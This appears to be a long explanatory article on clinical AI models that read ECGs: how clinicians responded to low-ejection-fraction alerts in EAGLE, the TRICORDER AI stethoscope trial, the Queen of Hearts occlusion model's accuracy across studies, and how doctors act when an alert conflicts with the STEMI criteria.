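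Mayo Clinic's announcement, *High adopters of AI-enabled screening tool*, reports that Rushlow's team had not expected a full doubling of the diagnosis rate. But the definition of adoption makes a doubling easy to produce. Suppose one group of clinicians scans 80% of its flagged patients and another scans 40%, and 40% of the scans in each group find a low ejection fraction, close to the rate in EAGLE. The first group will diagnose 32% of its flagged patients and the second 16%, even if both are equally good at choosing whom to scan.

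The patients differed too. Many of the scans that count as adoption would have happened without an alert, as they did in EAGLE's usual-care group. A clinician whose flagged patients are breathless will order more scans, find more disease and look like a high adopter. Rushlow and colleagues report an odds ratio of 1.62 (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.17), but the two percentages alone give a ratio of about 2.5. The reported ratio may be lower because it was adjusted for differences between the groups. If so, those differences account for a good part of the doubling.

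Chance probably also affected which clinicians counted as high adopters. EAGLE flagged 692 patients, or about four alerts per clinician over eight months. If 165 clinicians with identical habits had each received exactly four alerts and had a 50% chance of ordering a scan each time, about 52 of them (31%) would have ordered at least three scans and passed the cut-off.

High adopters were more often nurse practitioners or physician assistants than physicians, and more often worked in family medicine than in internal medicine. Chance would not easily explain these differences between the two groups. Mayo Clinic reported that age, gender, years of experience and number of patients were not significant factors. The lack of a clear link with experience is unsurprising because clinicians cannot confirm the condition on the tracing, but a study with so few alerts per person could easily miss a modest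 link.

High adopters also tended to have less complex patients. In its announcement, Mayo Clinic described them as "less experienced in dealing with complex patients", which is a different claim. A clinician whose patients have cancer, kidney failure and several earlier heart scans has more good reasons to set an alert aside, so some low adopters may have been using the model sensibly.

### Interviews with the busiest and the least responsive teams

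*Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction* (Barry, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 29 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, mostly in focus groups. They came from the five EAGLE care teams that had most often ordered a scan after an alert and the five that had done so least often. Neither the interviewers nor the clinicians knew which group a team was in, and the researchers found out only after coding the transcripts. All 29 clinicians had received at least one alert and could correctly describe what the model did.

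Barry and colleagues saw no prominent differences between the themes raised by high-adherence and low-adherence teams, so the clinicians' complaints don't easily explain low adherence. The obstacles the clinicians described may have lowered the scan rate in every team without causing the differences between teams. Some teams may also have ranked at the top or bottom for adherence because of their patients, or by chance. The interviews are therefore a good source of possible reasons for ignoring an alert, but they can't show which reasons mattered most.

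### Alerts that seemed wrong or unnecessary

One clinician thought the alerts they received about patients with known heart disease made no sense. EAGLE had excluded patients diagnosed with heart failure, but not all patients with other heart conditions.

Dismissing these alerts was reasonable if a recent echocardiogram had already measured the patient's ejection fraction, because the alert then added nothing, even if it was correct. But a patient with a past heart attack and no recent scan is more likely than most to have a weak ventricle, so the known heart disease should have made the alert more believable, and dismissing it would be underreliance. Many patients fall in between, with an echocardiogram from a few years ago, and clinicians complained that they had no clear guidance on when to order a new one.

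Another clinician had received only three alerts and knew all three patients well. One of them had end-stage liver failure. The clinician first thought that this patient's alert could not be valid, but then took that back and was unsure. A fatal illness is little reason to think that an alert is false, but it can be a good reason not to act on it. Similarly, some clinicians thought that cancer treatment should take priority over following up on an alert, unless the planned drugs could harm the heart.

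A few clinicians also doubted that treating a weak ventricle before it caused symptoms would help the patient in the long run. Barry and colleagues suspect that these clinicians did not know the treatment recommendations for such patients. A clinician who ignores a correct alert for this reason is underrelying on it, even though the mistake is about the treatment rather than the model.

### Emails, phone calls and unclear responsibility

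EAGLE sent its alerts by email because of security rules, regulation and technical barriers, which the clinicians didn't know about. They found it hard to connect the emails with the patient's chart. They rarely opened the full report in the health record, although Yao and colleagues had developed the report with groups of physicians. Clinicians who neither ordered a scan nor gave a reason for declining received more emails, which irritated them and left them unsure which alerts they had already dealt with.

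Alerts also tended to arrive when the patient was not there. One clinician said that ordering the scan would have been simple during a visit, but outside one it meant an extra half-hour phone call. Even a clinician who trusts the model completely may ignore an alert for this reason. If the patient does have a low ejection fraction, ignoring the alert is still underreliance, because the alert was correct. Timing the alert for the next appointment might solve this problem, though with some delay, whereas a better model would not.

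Many clinicians did not know whether the alert was theirs to handle. Barry and colleagues report that the system always notified the patient's primary care clinician, even if an emergency department had ordered the ECG, but Thao and colleagues, describing the same trial, say it notified the clinician who had ordered the ECG. One primary care clinician passed an alert on to the cardiologists who were already treating the patient in hospital. That is reasonable, but it is dangerous for a primary care clinician to assume that the hospital will act when the hospital has never seen the alert.

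In the Taiwanese trial, doctors received the warning while their patients were still on the ward, and more of the flagged patients then saw a cardiologist. Bollmann and colleagues conclude from the two trials that how an alert leads to a diagnosis depends on the setting. A hospital planning to install a model would therefore need to decide who will act on an alert before choosing how to send it.

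### Cost and awkward conversations

Clinicians worried about the cost of scans that turned out to be normal, which one of them put at several thousand dollars each. They also feared that alerts would fill the echocardiography schedule and delay patients with more urgent needs. In EAGLE, whose results were not yet available when the clinicians were interviewed, the total number of scans barely rose. That is reassuring about scheduling, but it doesn't help a patient who has to pay for a scan. Skipping the scan because of its cost is defensible if the clinician has discussed the cost with the patient, but otherwise the clinician has made the choice on the patient's behalf.

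Some clinicians found it hard to explain the alert to patients. One disliked phoning someone without warning to suggest heart failure "because a computer said so". The model gives no reason that clinicians could pass on, and they had no guidelines for explaining false positives. Another clinician expected patients to ask why such a good clinician had missed the problem. These conversations are uncomfortable, but that is a poor reason to withhold a useful test. Other clinicians compared the model to screening that patients already regard as routine, such as a blood test.

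Clinicians in EAGLE were asked for a reason whenever they declined a scan. Researchers could check those reasons against the patients' records to count how many refusals were justified. Barry and colleagues describe the kinds of reason but not their frequency. Naye, Ouellet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, reviewed 11 studies, including EAGLE and its follow-up analyses, and found none that reported how often clinicians agreed with, overrode or relied on the output. Rushlow and colleagues' adoption rate is close to a measure of agreement, but it does not distinguish a justified refusal from a neglected email.

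### Expectations formed by rule-based software

Clinicians who have never used a neural network ECG model already have opinions about it, some of them based on the software they know. *Physicians’ perspectives on artificial intelligence in electrocardiography in clinical practice* (Allgårdh, Helgesson and Kihlbom, 2026) reports interviews with 12 physicians in Stockholm in early 2024. All read ECGs daily or almost daily and saw the output of the same conventional software. Some trusted the software when it classified an ECG as normal. One physician was irritated by printed remarks about ST-segment and T-wave changes that they had already considered and dismissed.

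Allgårdh and colleagues suggest that such experiences will influence trust in newer models, because physicians may see them as an extension of a familiar and imperfect tool. If so, physicians could at first judge a model for low ejection fraction by the errors of rule-based software, which differ in kind from the model's own. The interviews cannot show whether this happens, since none of the 12 physicians had used a neural network model at work. Eight of them had also joined through referrals from earlier participants, so their views may be more alike than those of Stockholm's physicians in general.

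Several participants worried about overreliance and about losing the skill of reading ECGs. EAGLE suggests that clinicians more often ignore the alerts than rely on them too much, at least for low ejection fraction. The participants foresaw part of the reason, because they expected extra findings to create extra work.

One physician proposed treating the model's output like a laboratory result. It would arrive in an inbox and count only after a physician had compared it with the rest of the clinical information and signed it. That physician would be responsible if the diagnosis proved wrong. This would make clear who has to act, which clinicians in EAGLE were often unsure about, but signing the result would not show that it was correct. Allgårdh and colleagues warn that physicians could become formally responsible for information that is difficult to verify, explain or act on.

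They also point out that many patients have an ECG for an unrelated reason, such as an operation, and have not agreed to a search for hidden heart disease. This makes the unexpected phone call harder, because the patient may not know about the search.

### The TRICORDER trial of an AI stethoscope

Clinicians in EAGLE received alerts automatically, but those in a British trial had to start the test themselves. *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)* (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 205 general practices to receive a stethoscope with a built-in ECG or to continue as usual. The device records heart sounds and one ECG lead for 15 seconds. Three programs then report whether the patient is likely to have an ejection fraction of 40% or less, atrial fibrillation or valve disease.

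The stethoscopes did not increase diagnoses of heart failure. After 12 months, the rate of new diagnoses in practices with the stethoscopes was 0.94 times the rate in the other practices (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02). Hinze reports in *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined* that detection of atrial fibrillation and valve disease did not rise significantly either.

Clinicians rarely used the AI stethoscope. The 972 who tried it recorded 12,725 examinations, or about 13 each, in practices with 701,933 registered patients. Use also fell over time, and by the end of the 12 months, 70% of the practices had stopped using the stethoscopes or used them infrequently, according to the British Heart Foundation's *AI stethoscope can detect three heart conditions in 15 seconds*.

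In a protocol with the same main title, Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2025) planned to step in, for example with repeat training, if practices averaged fewer than five recordings a month. The average over the year was about 11, but a few enthusiastic users can keep an average above five even when most practices have nearly stopped recording.

So few examinations could barely have changed the total number of heart failure diagnoses. About two in every 1,000 registered patients received a new diagnosis during the trial. If the examined patients had that average risk, even doubling their diagnoses would have added only about 25 to the 1,342 in the stethoscope group. The possible increase was probably larger, because clinicians were more likely to examine people with symptoms. Still, the trial mainly tested the effect of giving practices the device, and it provides much less evidence about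 what happens when clinicians use it.

Kelshiker and colleagues also compared patients examined with the device with similar patients in the other practices. The examined patients were 2.33 times as likely to be diagnosed with heart failure, and the first news reports in 2025 featured this result. Thomas Lumley, a biostatistician, explains in StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026) that this comparison is no longer randomised. Clinicians chose whom to examine and may have picked patients they already suspected of having heart failure. Matching patients on recorded characteristics cannot fully correct for this. The comparison also covers only about half of the examined patients, because the researchers could not link the others to their records.

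Two-thirds of the patients whom the device flagged for suspected heart failure did not have it. That may have discouraged some clinicians, but in Medcalf's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, Kelshiker says use declined in some practices because the device added steps to routine care and did not connect well with the health records. Clinicians in EAGLE had made similar complaints about the emails they received.

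### How early alerts may affect later ones

Besides poor workflow, early alerts that look implausible may make clinicians trust the model less and pay less attention to later alerts, even correct ones. The clinician who had received alerts about patients with known heart disease said that after the first couple, "I started almost disregarding." This is one person's recollection, so it cannot show how common the reaction is.

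That reaction is plausible, though, because clinicians see so few alerts. A typical clinician in EAGLE saw about four in eight months, so the first two were half the total. Roughly 39% of the scans done after an alert showed a low ejection fraction. If the same share of all alerts was correct, the first two would both have been wrong for 37% of clinicians. Two false alarms are therefore weak evidence against the model, but a clinician who has to explain two normal scans may not see it that way.

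The clinician in the focus group seems to have judged the alerts by how well they fit the patient's history, without waiting for a scan. Some of those alerts may have been correct but redundant, so a clinician can learn to distrust a model from correct outputs. That distrust is hard to undo, because a clinician who ignores later alerts doesn't order the echocardiograms that could confirm them.

Hospitals could reduce the problem by withholding alerts about patients whose records already show a low ejection fraction. They could also include the date and result of the last echocardiogram in the alert, so that clinicians can see whether the alert contains new information. Barry and colleagues' interviewees similarly suggested tailoring the model's use to particular groups of patients and telling clinicians in advance how often to expect an alert.

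Researchers could use EAGLE's records to test whether early alerts have this effect. They would compare clinicians whose first alert led to a diagnosis with those whose first alert led to a normal scan or concerned a patient with known heart disease. If disappointing first alerts discourage clinicians, the second group should have ordered fewer scans after later alerts about similar patients.

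## Detecting a blocked coronary artery without classic ST elevation

A blocked coronary artery needs emergency treatment because the heart muscle beyond the blockage is dying. Many patients with a blocked artery never meet the STEMI criteria that usually trigger this treatment. Powerful Medical, a Slovak company, trained a neural network called Queen of Hearts to detect these blockages from the ECG alone. In published studies it found between half and nine-tenths of them, depending largely on which patients the researchers included.

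### Why the STEMI criteria miss occlusions

An occlusion myocardial infarction (OMI) is a heart attack from an acutely blocked coronary artery, whether or not the ECG meets the STEMI criteria. The European criteria, as given in *Bifascicular Block Associated With Myocardial Infarction* (Granata, Russo and colleagues, 2025), require the ST segment to rise by at least 1 mm in two neighbouring leads. In leads V2 and V3, at the front of the chest, the threshold is 1.5 mm for women, 2 mm for men aged 40 or over and 2.5 mm for younger men.

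An artery can close without producing enough ST elevation to meet the threshold. Sometimes the T waves change first, becoming too tall and broad for the QRS complexes before them in the affected leads, while the ST segment stays close to the baseline. Cardiologists call these hyperacute T waves, and a patient who has them may not reach the threshold in any lead.

The ECG shows a different pattern when the blocked artery supplies the back wall of the heart. None of the 12 standard leads lies over that wall. Leads V1 to V4, at the front of the chest, record from the opposite side, so ST elevation at the back appears in them as ST depression. Only ST elevation counts toward the criteria, although a reader who turned the tracings from those leads upside down would see the elevation.

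*Improved Detection of Acute Coronary Occlusion Myocardial Infarction* (Lindow, Nyström and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of three studies in which the STEMI criteria detected 43% of occlusions. It also cites evidence that about a quarter of patients whose heart attack did not meet the criteria had a completely blocked artery. Guidelines generally allow such patients to wait up to 24 hours for angiography.

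The ST elevation criteria also flag people whose ST segment is raised for a reason other than an occlusion. *Detecting Occlusion Myocardial Infarction with an AI-Powered ECG Model* (Hellerman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 20 of 88 patients who met the criteria at Stony Brook University Hospital in New York had no occlusion.

### How researchers decide that an artery was blocked

Researchers need an angiogram to confirm an occlusion, but it often comes hours after the ECG, and the artery may have reopened by then. Cardiologists grade the flow they see on the TIMI scale, from 0 (none) to 3 (normal). If a study counts only grades 0 and 1 as occlusions, it will miss arteries that reopened before the angiogram, but counting higher grades as well will include some arteries that never closed.

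The first published test of Queen of Hearts, *International evaluation of an artificial intelligence–powered electrocardiogram model* (Herman, Meyers and colleagues, 2023), compared several definitions of a blocked artery. The main one required symptoms, a rise in troponin (a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood) and a culprit artery with flow of grade 0 or 1. Flow of grade 2 or 3 also counted if doctors had opened the artery urgently. The table shows the model's accuracy at the same threshold under three of these definitions.

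| What counted as an occlusion | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow grade 0–1 only | 87.5% | 86.9% | 48.5% |
| Grade 0–1, or grade 2–3 with very high troponin | 84.5% | 91.6% | 69.1% |
| Grade 0–1, or grade 2–3 with urgent treatment (main definition) | 80.6% | 93.7% | 78.0% |

About half of the alerts were wrong under the strictest definition of occlusion, compared with fewer than a quarter under the main definition. The main definition may overstate how accurately both doctors and programs read the ECG. Doctors decide on urgent treatment partly from the ECG, so a patient with an alarming tracing was more likely to count as having had an occlusion.

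The Swedish registry used by Lindow and colleagues had no flow grades, so they combined its entries with angiogram reports and troponin levels, and assigned the diagnoses before running the model. The ECG influenced the diagnosis only for 22 patients who had died within three days without an angiogram. Reviewers classified 15 of them as having occlusions. Lindow and colleagues accept that another definition of occlusion would change their absolute figures, but expect it to have little effect on comparisons between methods.

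### How Queen of Hearts works

Herman and colleagues trained the first version on 18,616 ECGs from 10,543 patients with suspected heart attacks or unstable coronary disease. Many came from a heart centre in Aalst, Belgium. The labels drew on angiograms and on ECG readings by two emergency physicians, Stephen Smith and Pendell Meyers, who have published much of the research on subtle signs of occlusion.

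The network takes 2.5 seconds of each lead and outputs a score between 0 and 1, as the 2019 ejection fraction model does. The first version classified an ECG as showing an occlusion if the score was above 0.1106. Powerful Medical later retrained the model on more than 200,000 ECGs, and the new version uses a threshold of 0.5.

A clinician can photograph a paper ECG with a phone, and the PMcardio app converts the picture back into voltages. The version that Hellerman and colleagues tested labeled each ECG "OMI" or "Not OMI" with low, medium or high confidence. The software can also highlight parts of the tracing. The version in Karim, Helseth and colleagues (2025), *Artificial Intelligence Detection of Occlusive Myocardial Infarction from Electrocardiograms*, could not compare a patient's successive ECGs, which a doctor would normally do.

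Clinicians should not read the score as a probability. In the Swedish study, even among patients who scored above 0.95, 28% of alerts were wrong according to the published counts and about 42% according to the published percentages. Lindow and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy.

Al-Zaiti and colleagues designed a model in 2023 that, according to Herman and colleagues, combines 73 hand-selected features of the waveform with clinical information. A program measures the tracing, much as rule-based software does, but machine learning determines how to weigh the measurements. Lindow and colleagues report that Al-Zaiti's team trained it on ambulance ECGs from 4,026 patients, leaving out those with obvious STEMI. On outside data, its AUC was 0.87, and it outperformed both practising clinicians and rule-based software.

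A clinician could in principle check any of the 73 measurements on the tracing, but could not work out in their head how the model weighs them all. Nobody has yet compared this model with Queen of Hearts on the same patients.

### Accuracy in different groups of patients

Herman and colleagues tested the first version on 2,222 patients, 22% of whom had an occlusion. The model detected 81% of the occlusions, compared with 33% for the STEMI criteria, but it also raised more false alarms. When the researchers increased the model's threshold to give it about the same specificity as the criteria, it still detected 66%. Smith and Meyers, reading the same ECGs without clinical information, detected 73%. Because they had helped label the training data, the model's agreement with them is not independent confirmation.

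In the United States, researchers have mostly studied patients for whom the emergency catheterization team had already been activated. Granata and colleagues summarise the largest of these studies, which covered 1,032 activations at three hospitals. The model identified 92% of the true STEMIs, compared with 71% for routine ECG reading. False positives fell from 42% to 8%. The 42% is the share of all activations in which the patient did not have a STEMI, but Granata and colleagues do not give the denominator for the 8%.

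In a smaller Houston study, *An artificial intelligence model for electrocardiogram detection of occlusion myocardial infarction*, Cooper, Genova and colleagues (2025) examined 304 activations, of which 118 were false alarms. The model correctly gave a negative result in 86 of the false alarms but missed 20 of the 186 patients with an occlusion. Following the model every time would have avoided 86 unnecessary activations but risked delaying treatment for those 20 patients.

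Studies of activations cannot measure how many occlusions a hospital misses, because they leave out patients whose occlusion nobody suspected. The Swedish study by Lindow and colleagues avoids much of this problem because it included patients with chest pain regardless of what their ECG showed. Of the 24,511 patients, who came to five emergency departments, 467 (1.9%) had an occlusion.

| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
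|---|---|---|---|
| Queen of Hearts | 52% | 99% | 51% |
| STEMI criteria | 23% | 98% | 17% |
| STEMI criteria with extra leads and rules | 41% | 95% | 14% |
| Glasgow program (rule-based) | 32% | 98% | 26% |

Queen of Hearts did better than the rule-based methods on every measure, but it missed 224 of the 467 occlusions. Of the 480 patients it flagged, 243 had an occlusion and 133 had a heart attack without one. Only about one in five flagged patients had no heart attack.

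Powerful Medical has links to much of this evidence. Several of its staff co-wrote the paper on the first test, and Herman, its chief medical officer, led the study of 1,032 activations. Public bodies and a heart charity paid for the Swedish research, but its co-authors included Herman, Smith and Meyers, who all hold shares in the company. The company ran the software for the Houston and Swedish studies without seeing the patients' outcomes. This protects against adjusting the results to fit those outcomes, but not against choosing a favourable design or emphasis. Hellerman and colleagues list only hospital affiliations.

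### ECGs that software or doctors misread

Karim and colleagues collected 42 cases of proven occlusion in which rule-based software had called at least one ECG normal. The software had called the first ECG normal in 37 of them, and Queen of Hearts flagged 29 of those 37. These cases are a good argument for having emergency physicians promptly review ECGs that the software calls normal, although some researchers have proposed that this is unnecessary.

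Karim and colleagues' cases are much weaker evidence of the model's accuracy. The study included a case only if Smith had recognised the occlusion on an ECG that the software labelled normal, so it left out occlusions with no sign he could see. Every patient had an occlusion, so the study cannot show how often the model would raise a false alarm on a truly normal ECG. Smith, Meyers and Herman were again co-authors.

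In *Human vs Artificial Intelligence in Detecting Coronary Occlusions in ST-Elevation Myocardial Infarction*, Zimmerli, Dupre and colleagues (2026) compared a model with three interventional cardiologists on 33 patients' ECGs, chosen because doctors in Lausanne had found them hard to interpret. The model flagged all 13 occlusions, while the cardiologists found 8, 11 and 8, and all three agreed on only 18 of the 33 tracings. But the model also flagged 8 of the 20 patients without an occlusion. With only 13 occlusions, its true sensitivity could be as low as 75%. The researchers counted any narrowing of 90% or more as an occlusion.

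### Why sensitivity fell to 52%

The published results can be used to compare occlusions that met the STEMI criteria with those that did not. The Swedish percentages come from subtracting one set of published counts from another. The Stony Brook percentages include only high-confidence alerts, and the percentages from the first test are per ECG rather than per patient.

| Study | Found among occlusions meeting STEMI criteria | Found among other occlusions |
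|---|---|---|
| Herman and colleagues | 93% | 68% |
| Hellerman and colleagues | 97% (66 of 68) | 66% (49 of 74) |
| Lindow and colleagues | 93% (100 of 107) | 40% (143 of 360) |

The model found nearly all the occlusions that met STEMI criteria at every site. Only 23% of the Swedish occlusions met them, compared with 48% at Stony Brook, because Swedish ambulance crews who recognise a STEMI bypass the emergency department and take the patient directly to the catheterization laboratory or coronary care unit.

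That difference explains only part of the fall in sensitivity. If the model had detected classic and other occlusions in Sweden at the Stony Brook rates, its overall sensitivity would have been about 73%. The rest of the fall comes from occlusions without classic ST elevation, which were evidently harder to detect in Sweden. At Stony Brook, patients entered the study only after an emergency physician suspected an occlusion, partly from the ECG. The Swedish study also included patients whose ECGs had not alarmed anyone.

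The choice of ECG probably matters too. Lindow and colleagues used only each patient's first ECG, which cannot show a blockage that occurs later. Herman and colleagues used the most suspicious of several ECGs, and Cooper and colleagues used the one that most influenced the decision to call the team.

A hospital should therefore expect sensitivity near 90% only among patients for whom its staff would already have called the team. For other patients with chest pain, the Swedish figure is a better estimate, at least where ambulances take the obvious cases elsewhere.

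### What a negative result is worth

In Sweden, 99% of patients with a negative result had no occlusion, but that figure is high mainly because 98% of all the patients had none. A negative result lowered the risk of occlusion from 1.9% to 0.9%.

A negative result multiplied the odds of an occlusion by 0.48. For a patient whose symptoms suggest a 20% risk, that would lower the risk to about 11%, which is far too high to stop investigating. In the Houston data, occlusions were also common among strongly suspected patients with a negative result, occurring in 20 of 106.

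Lowering the model's threshold from 0.5 to 0.05 would have helped little. The model would have flagged 1,118 Swedish patients instead of 480 and still missed 167 of the 467 occlusions. Applying the STEMI criteria as a backup would have caught only seven of the occlusions the model missed, while adding about 455 false alarms.

Lindow and colleagues describe a 62-year-old man who may have been one of those seven. Queen of Hearts scored his ECG 0.49, just below the threshold, although it met the STEMI criteria and the rule-based program had printed "Septal ST elevation, consider acute infarct". A doctor who dismissed the visible elevation because of the model's negative result would have been overrelying on the model. For a 68-year-old woman with an occlusion, the rule-based program reported early repolarization, a harmless pattern, but Queen of Hearts scored her ECG 0.93. Rejecting that alert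 because of the printout would have been underreliance.

Developers in South Korea designed a model specifically to rule out acute heart attacks, with or without an occlusion. They tested it in ROMIAE, a study of patients in Korean emergency departments. Chen and colleagues report an AUC of 0.878 and, at a very low threshold, a sensitivity of 99.6%.

The developers then trained a second version on ROMIAE data. *External validation of an artificial intelligence–based ECG algorithm* (Champetier, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 12,630 patients in two European groups. The AUC for any heart attack was 0.79 in one group and 0.84 in the other, down from 0.91 in Korea. The drop was again partly due to the mix of patients. The model was worse at detecting heart attacks caused by a mismatch between the heart's oxygen supply and its needs, which made up about a fifth of heart attacks in the European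 groups, compared with 5% in Korea.

At its low threshold, the second version missed only four of the occlusions in the two European groups. A negative result is therefore much stronger evidence against an occlusion than one from Queen of Hearts, but only 14% of patients in one group and 19% in the other received one. At the higher threshold for suspecting a heart attack, the model found 77–78% of occlusions, with a PPV of 25–28%. A single troponin test was better than the model at detecting heart attacks in general, although the laboratory result often takes more than an hour. Several authors worked for Medical AI, which makes the model, and the funders included a Korean government institute and makers of troponin tests.

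### The dispute over the occlusion concept

Sceptics can object that doctors cannot be certain of an occlusion when they have to make the decision, because it is only diagnosed afterwards. Studies also define occlusion differently. The STEMI criteria, whatever their faults, are a rule that doctors can apply to the tracing at the time. Many of the subtle ECG signs of occlusion are also hard to learn, and Hellerman and colleagues acknowledge that less experienced readers often disagree about them.

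False alarms can also lead to emergency procedures in people without an occlusion. Sending every flagged Swedish patient to immediate angiography would have meant 237 such procedures, alongside 243 in people with an occlusion. Herman and colleagues cite evidence that patients with an unrecognised occlusion die about twice as often as other patients whose heart attack does not meet the STEMI criteria. But a blocked artery may cause a larger heart attack, so the comparison does not show how many of these deaths faster treatment would prevent.

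Supporters reply that the STEMI criteria are themselves a poor, indirect sign of a blocked artery. Doctors also disagree with one another when applying them. Hellerman and colleagues cite studies in which doctors using the criteria had a sensitivity of 65–70% and called the catheterization team unnecessarily in 36% of cases. The American College of Cardiology already accepts several patterns without classic ST elevation as equivalent to STEMI, including hyperacute T waves and infarction of the back wall. These exceptions make it hard to defend a millimetre threshold as the boundary between patients who need an emergency procedure and those who can wait.

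The supporters have the better argument about diagnosis, since every study here found occlusions that the criteria missed. There is much less evidence on treatment. Marchetta, Granata and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Acute Coronary Syndromes*, note that the first international test did not examine whether using the model would speed up treatment or improve outcomes. *A deep learning ECG model for identification and localization* describes another occlusion model, developed and tested with 540,372 emergency ECGs, and also calls for randomised trials. Until such trials report, an alert is a strong reason to urgently reassess a patient with chest pain, but a negative result does not justify cancelling a reassessment.

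## Acting on an occlusion alert

Before doctors can open a blocked coronary artery, someone has to recognise the emergency on the ECG and call in the catheterization team. An alert from a neural network model can speed this up, but the first person to see it often cannot call the team alone. Two randomised trials have reported faster treatment with alerts. Only one covers occlusions without classic ST elevation, and its researchers had not published their main result by the summer of 2026.

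### Who sees the alert and who calls the team

In many regions, ambulance staff record the first ECG and a cardiologist at the hospital reads it. Granata and colleagues describe an Italian case in which an emergency physician sent the ECG over a wireless network to a cardiac intensive care unit, where doctors diagnosed a heart attack and arranged emergency angiography. They ran Queen of Hearts on the ECG only after they had decided what to do.

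Elsewhere the emergency physician calls the team directly. Powerful Medical's *Independent evaluation of an AI guided pathway for acute coronary occlusion* summarises 495 such calls at a Californian hospital between 2020 and 2023. Only 260 of the patients had an occlusion, so physicians often called the team wrongly before any model was involved.

According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Time for a Diagnostic Paradigm Shift From STEMI/NSTEMI to OMI/NOMI (DIFOCCULT-3)*, the first doctor to see a patient in this Turkish trial photographs the ECG with a phone, and the Queen of Hearts app displays either "OMI" or "Not-OMI". After an "OMI" result, the doctor must inform the interventional cardiologist on duty, who makes the final decision and can also consider the patient's symptoms, troponin level and a bedside ultrasound of the heart. If the first ECG is inconclusive, staff repeat it every 15 minutes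 for an hour.

Paramedics may soon see the alert first. Powerful Medical (2026) announced in September that ambulance monitors made by the German company corpuls will be able to send ECGs to Queen of Hearts and receive the result within seconds, before the crew chooses a hospital. Cardiologists at the receiving hospital will be able to see the same result. The announcement says the alert arrives "validated rather than as a raw ECG", a description that invites overreliance. If the paramedic and the cardiologist both simply accept the output, neither has checked it independently, so the cardiologist still needs to look at the tracing.

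### Faster treatment of STEMI in Taiwan

The Taiwanese trial, ARISE, included 43,234 patients and tested alerts for heart attacks with classic ST elevation. Lin and colleagues published the results in 2024, and *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* (Hadida Barzilai, Sudri and colleagues, 2025) summarises them. Among patients treated through the emergency department, the median door-to-balloon time, from arrival to the opening of the artery, was 82 minutes with alerts and 96 minutes without (p = 0.002).

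Most of the 43,234 patients had no heart attack, so the comparison of treatment times covers far fewer people. Chen and colleagues report that 89.5% of the model's alerts were correct, with a 95% confidence interval of 85.3% to 93.6%. An interval that wide implies that there were only about 200 alerts.

Alerts could have saved time in two ways. The model may have recognised heart attacks that the doctor on duty had overlooked, or it may have notified doctors before anyone had looked at the tracing. ARISE compared alerts with usual care, so it tested both effects together. Chen and colleagues add that the time from ECG to balloon also fell, so at least part of the gain came after the recording, but either effect could explain this. Faster notification probably accounts for much of the gain, because trained readers can usually see a STEMI once they look. Researchers could separate the effects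 by adding a third group in which the system immediately sends every ECG to a cardiologist without the model's verdict.

Doctors can check a STEMI alert against the thresholds they already use. ARISE therefore provides little evidence on whether they should follow a model when its result conflicts with those thresholds.

### When the model and the STEMI criteria disagree

The Swedish study by Lindow and colleagues gives the best idea of which side is usually right. The table combines their published counts and percentages for 24,511 patients with chest pain. Some figures are marked "about" because some of the percentages were rounded.

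| Result on the first ECG | Patients | Patients with an occlusion | Share with an occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and STEMI criteria both positive | about 170 | 100 | about 60% |
| Only the model positive | about 310 | 143 | about 46% |
| Only the STEMI criteria positive | about 460 | 7 | about 1.5% |
| Neither positive | about 23,570 | 217 | 0.9% |

If doctors had sent every patient flagged only by the model to emergency angiography, they would have done about 1.2 procedures on people without an occlusion for each occlusion found. For patients who met only the STEMI criteria, the ratio would have been 65 to 1. A doctor who accepts that ratio for the STEMI criteria has little reason to reject the much lower one for the model, yet guidelines normally reserve immediate treatment for patients who meet the criteria.

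#### The model reports an occlusion but the criteria are not met

An Italian study found model-only alerts more reliable than the Swedish one did. NDTV's *AI-Based ECG Analysis Shows Higher Accuracy In Identifying Occlusive Heart Attack* reports on 1,490 patients in Bolzano who had suspected heart attacks without ST elevation. An ECG app flagged an occlusion in 108 of them, correctly in 91 (84%), and missed 27 other occlusions. Only 283 patients had angiography, and doctors used troponin levels to rule out occlusions in the rest, so the study may have missed some occlusions.

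When a doctor ignores a correct alert, the patient usually waits longer for treatment. In *Impact of guidelines-directed very-high-risk criteria in the identification and management*, Milzi, Landi and colleagues (2026) examined 592 patients who had an occlusion but no ST elevation. The patients' median time from first medical contact to treatment was 23 hours, and only 3.6% were treated within two hours, the target for STEMI.

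Guidelines recommend immediate angiography for patients without ST elevation if they have very-high-risk signs such as persistent pain or shock. Milzi and colleagues found that 58.1% of the patients with an occlusion met the European version of these criteria, but only 4.7% of those who met them were treated within two hours. The data come from a trial that predates the guidelines, so practice may have improved since.

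Following a wrong alert exposes the patient to an emergency procedure and occupies a team that another patient may need. But the harm is often smaller than "false alarm" suggests. In Sweden, more than half of the patients the model wrongly flagged had a heart attack without an occlusion, and many would have had angiography within a day or so anyway.

Acting on an alert is riskier when the patient cannot reach a catheterization laboratory in time. Ambulance doctors may then give a drug that dissolves clots but can cause a stroke from bleeding in the brain. José Eduardo Krieger, a Brazilian researcher who helped develop another occlusion model, says in Estado de Minas' *IA detecta infarto grave e localiza artéria bloqueada com alta precisão* (2026) that AI could make doctors more confident about giving the drug when its benefit exceeds the risk. But a patient without an occlusion would face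 the risk of bleeding with no blocked artery to open. An alert may therefore be strong enough to justify emergency angiography but not the drug. DIFOCCULT-3 excludes patients who received the drug, so the trial cannot show whether an alert justifies giving it.

Doctors can look for subtle signs that support an alert, such as hyperacute T waves. These signs make an occlusion more likely, but their absence is weak evidence against it. *Evidence for Electrocardiographic Patterns Identifying Acute Coronary Occlusion* (2026) concludes that research on most individual patterns is fragmentary, including research on how to define them and distinguish them from harmless lookalikes.

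#### The criteria are met but the model reports no occlusion

The Swedish figures suggest that the model is usually right in this situation, in which case calling off the team would spare the patient an invasive procedure. If the model is wrong, calling off the team leaves heart muscle dying in a patient who would have been sent for treatment under the ordinary rules.

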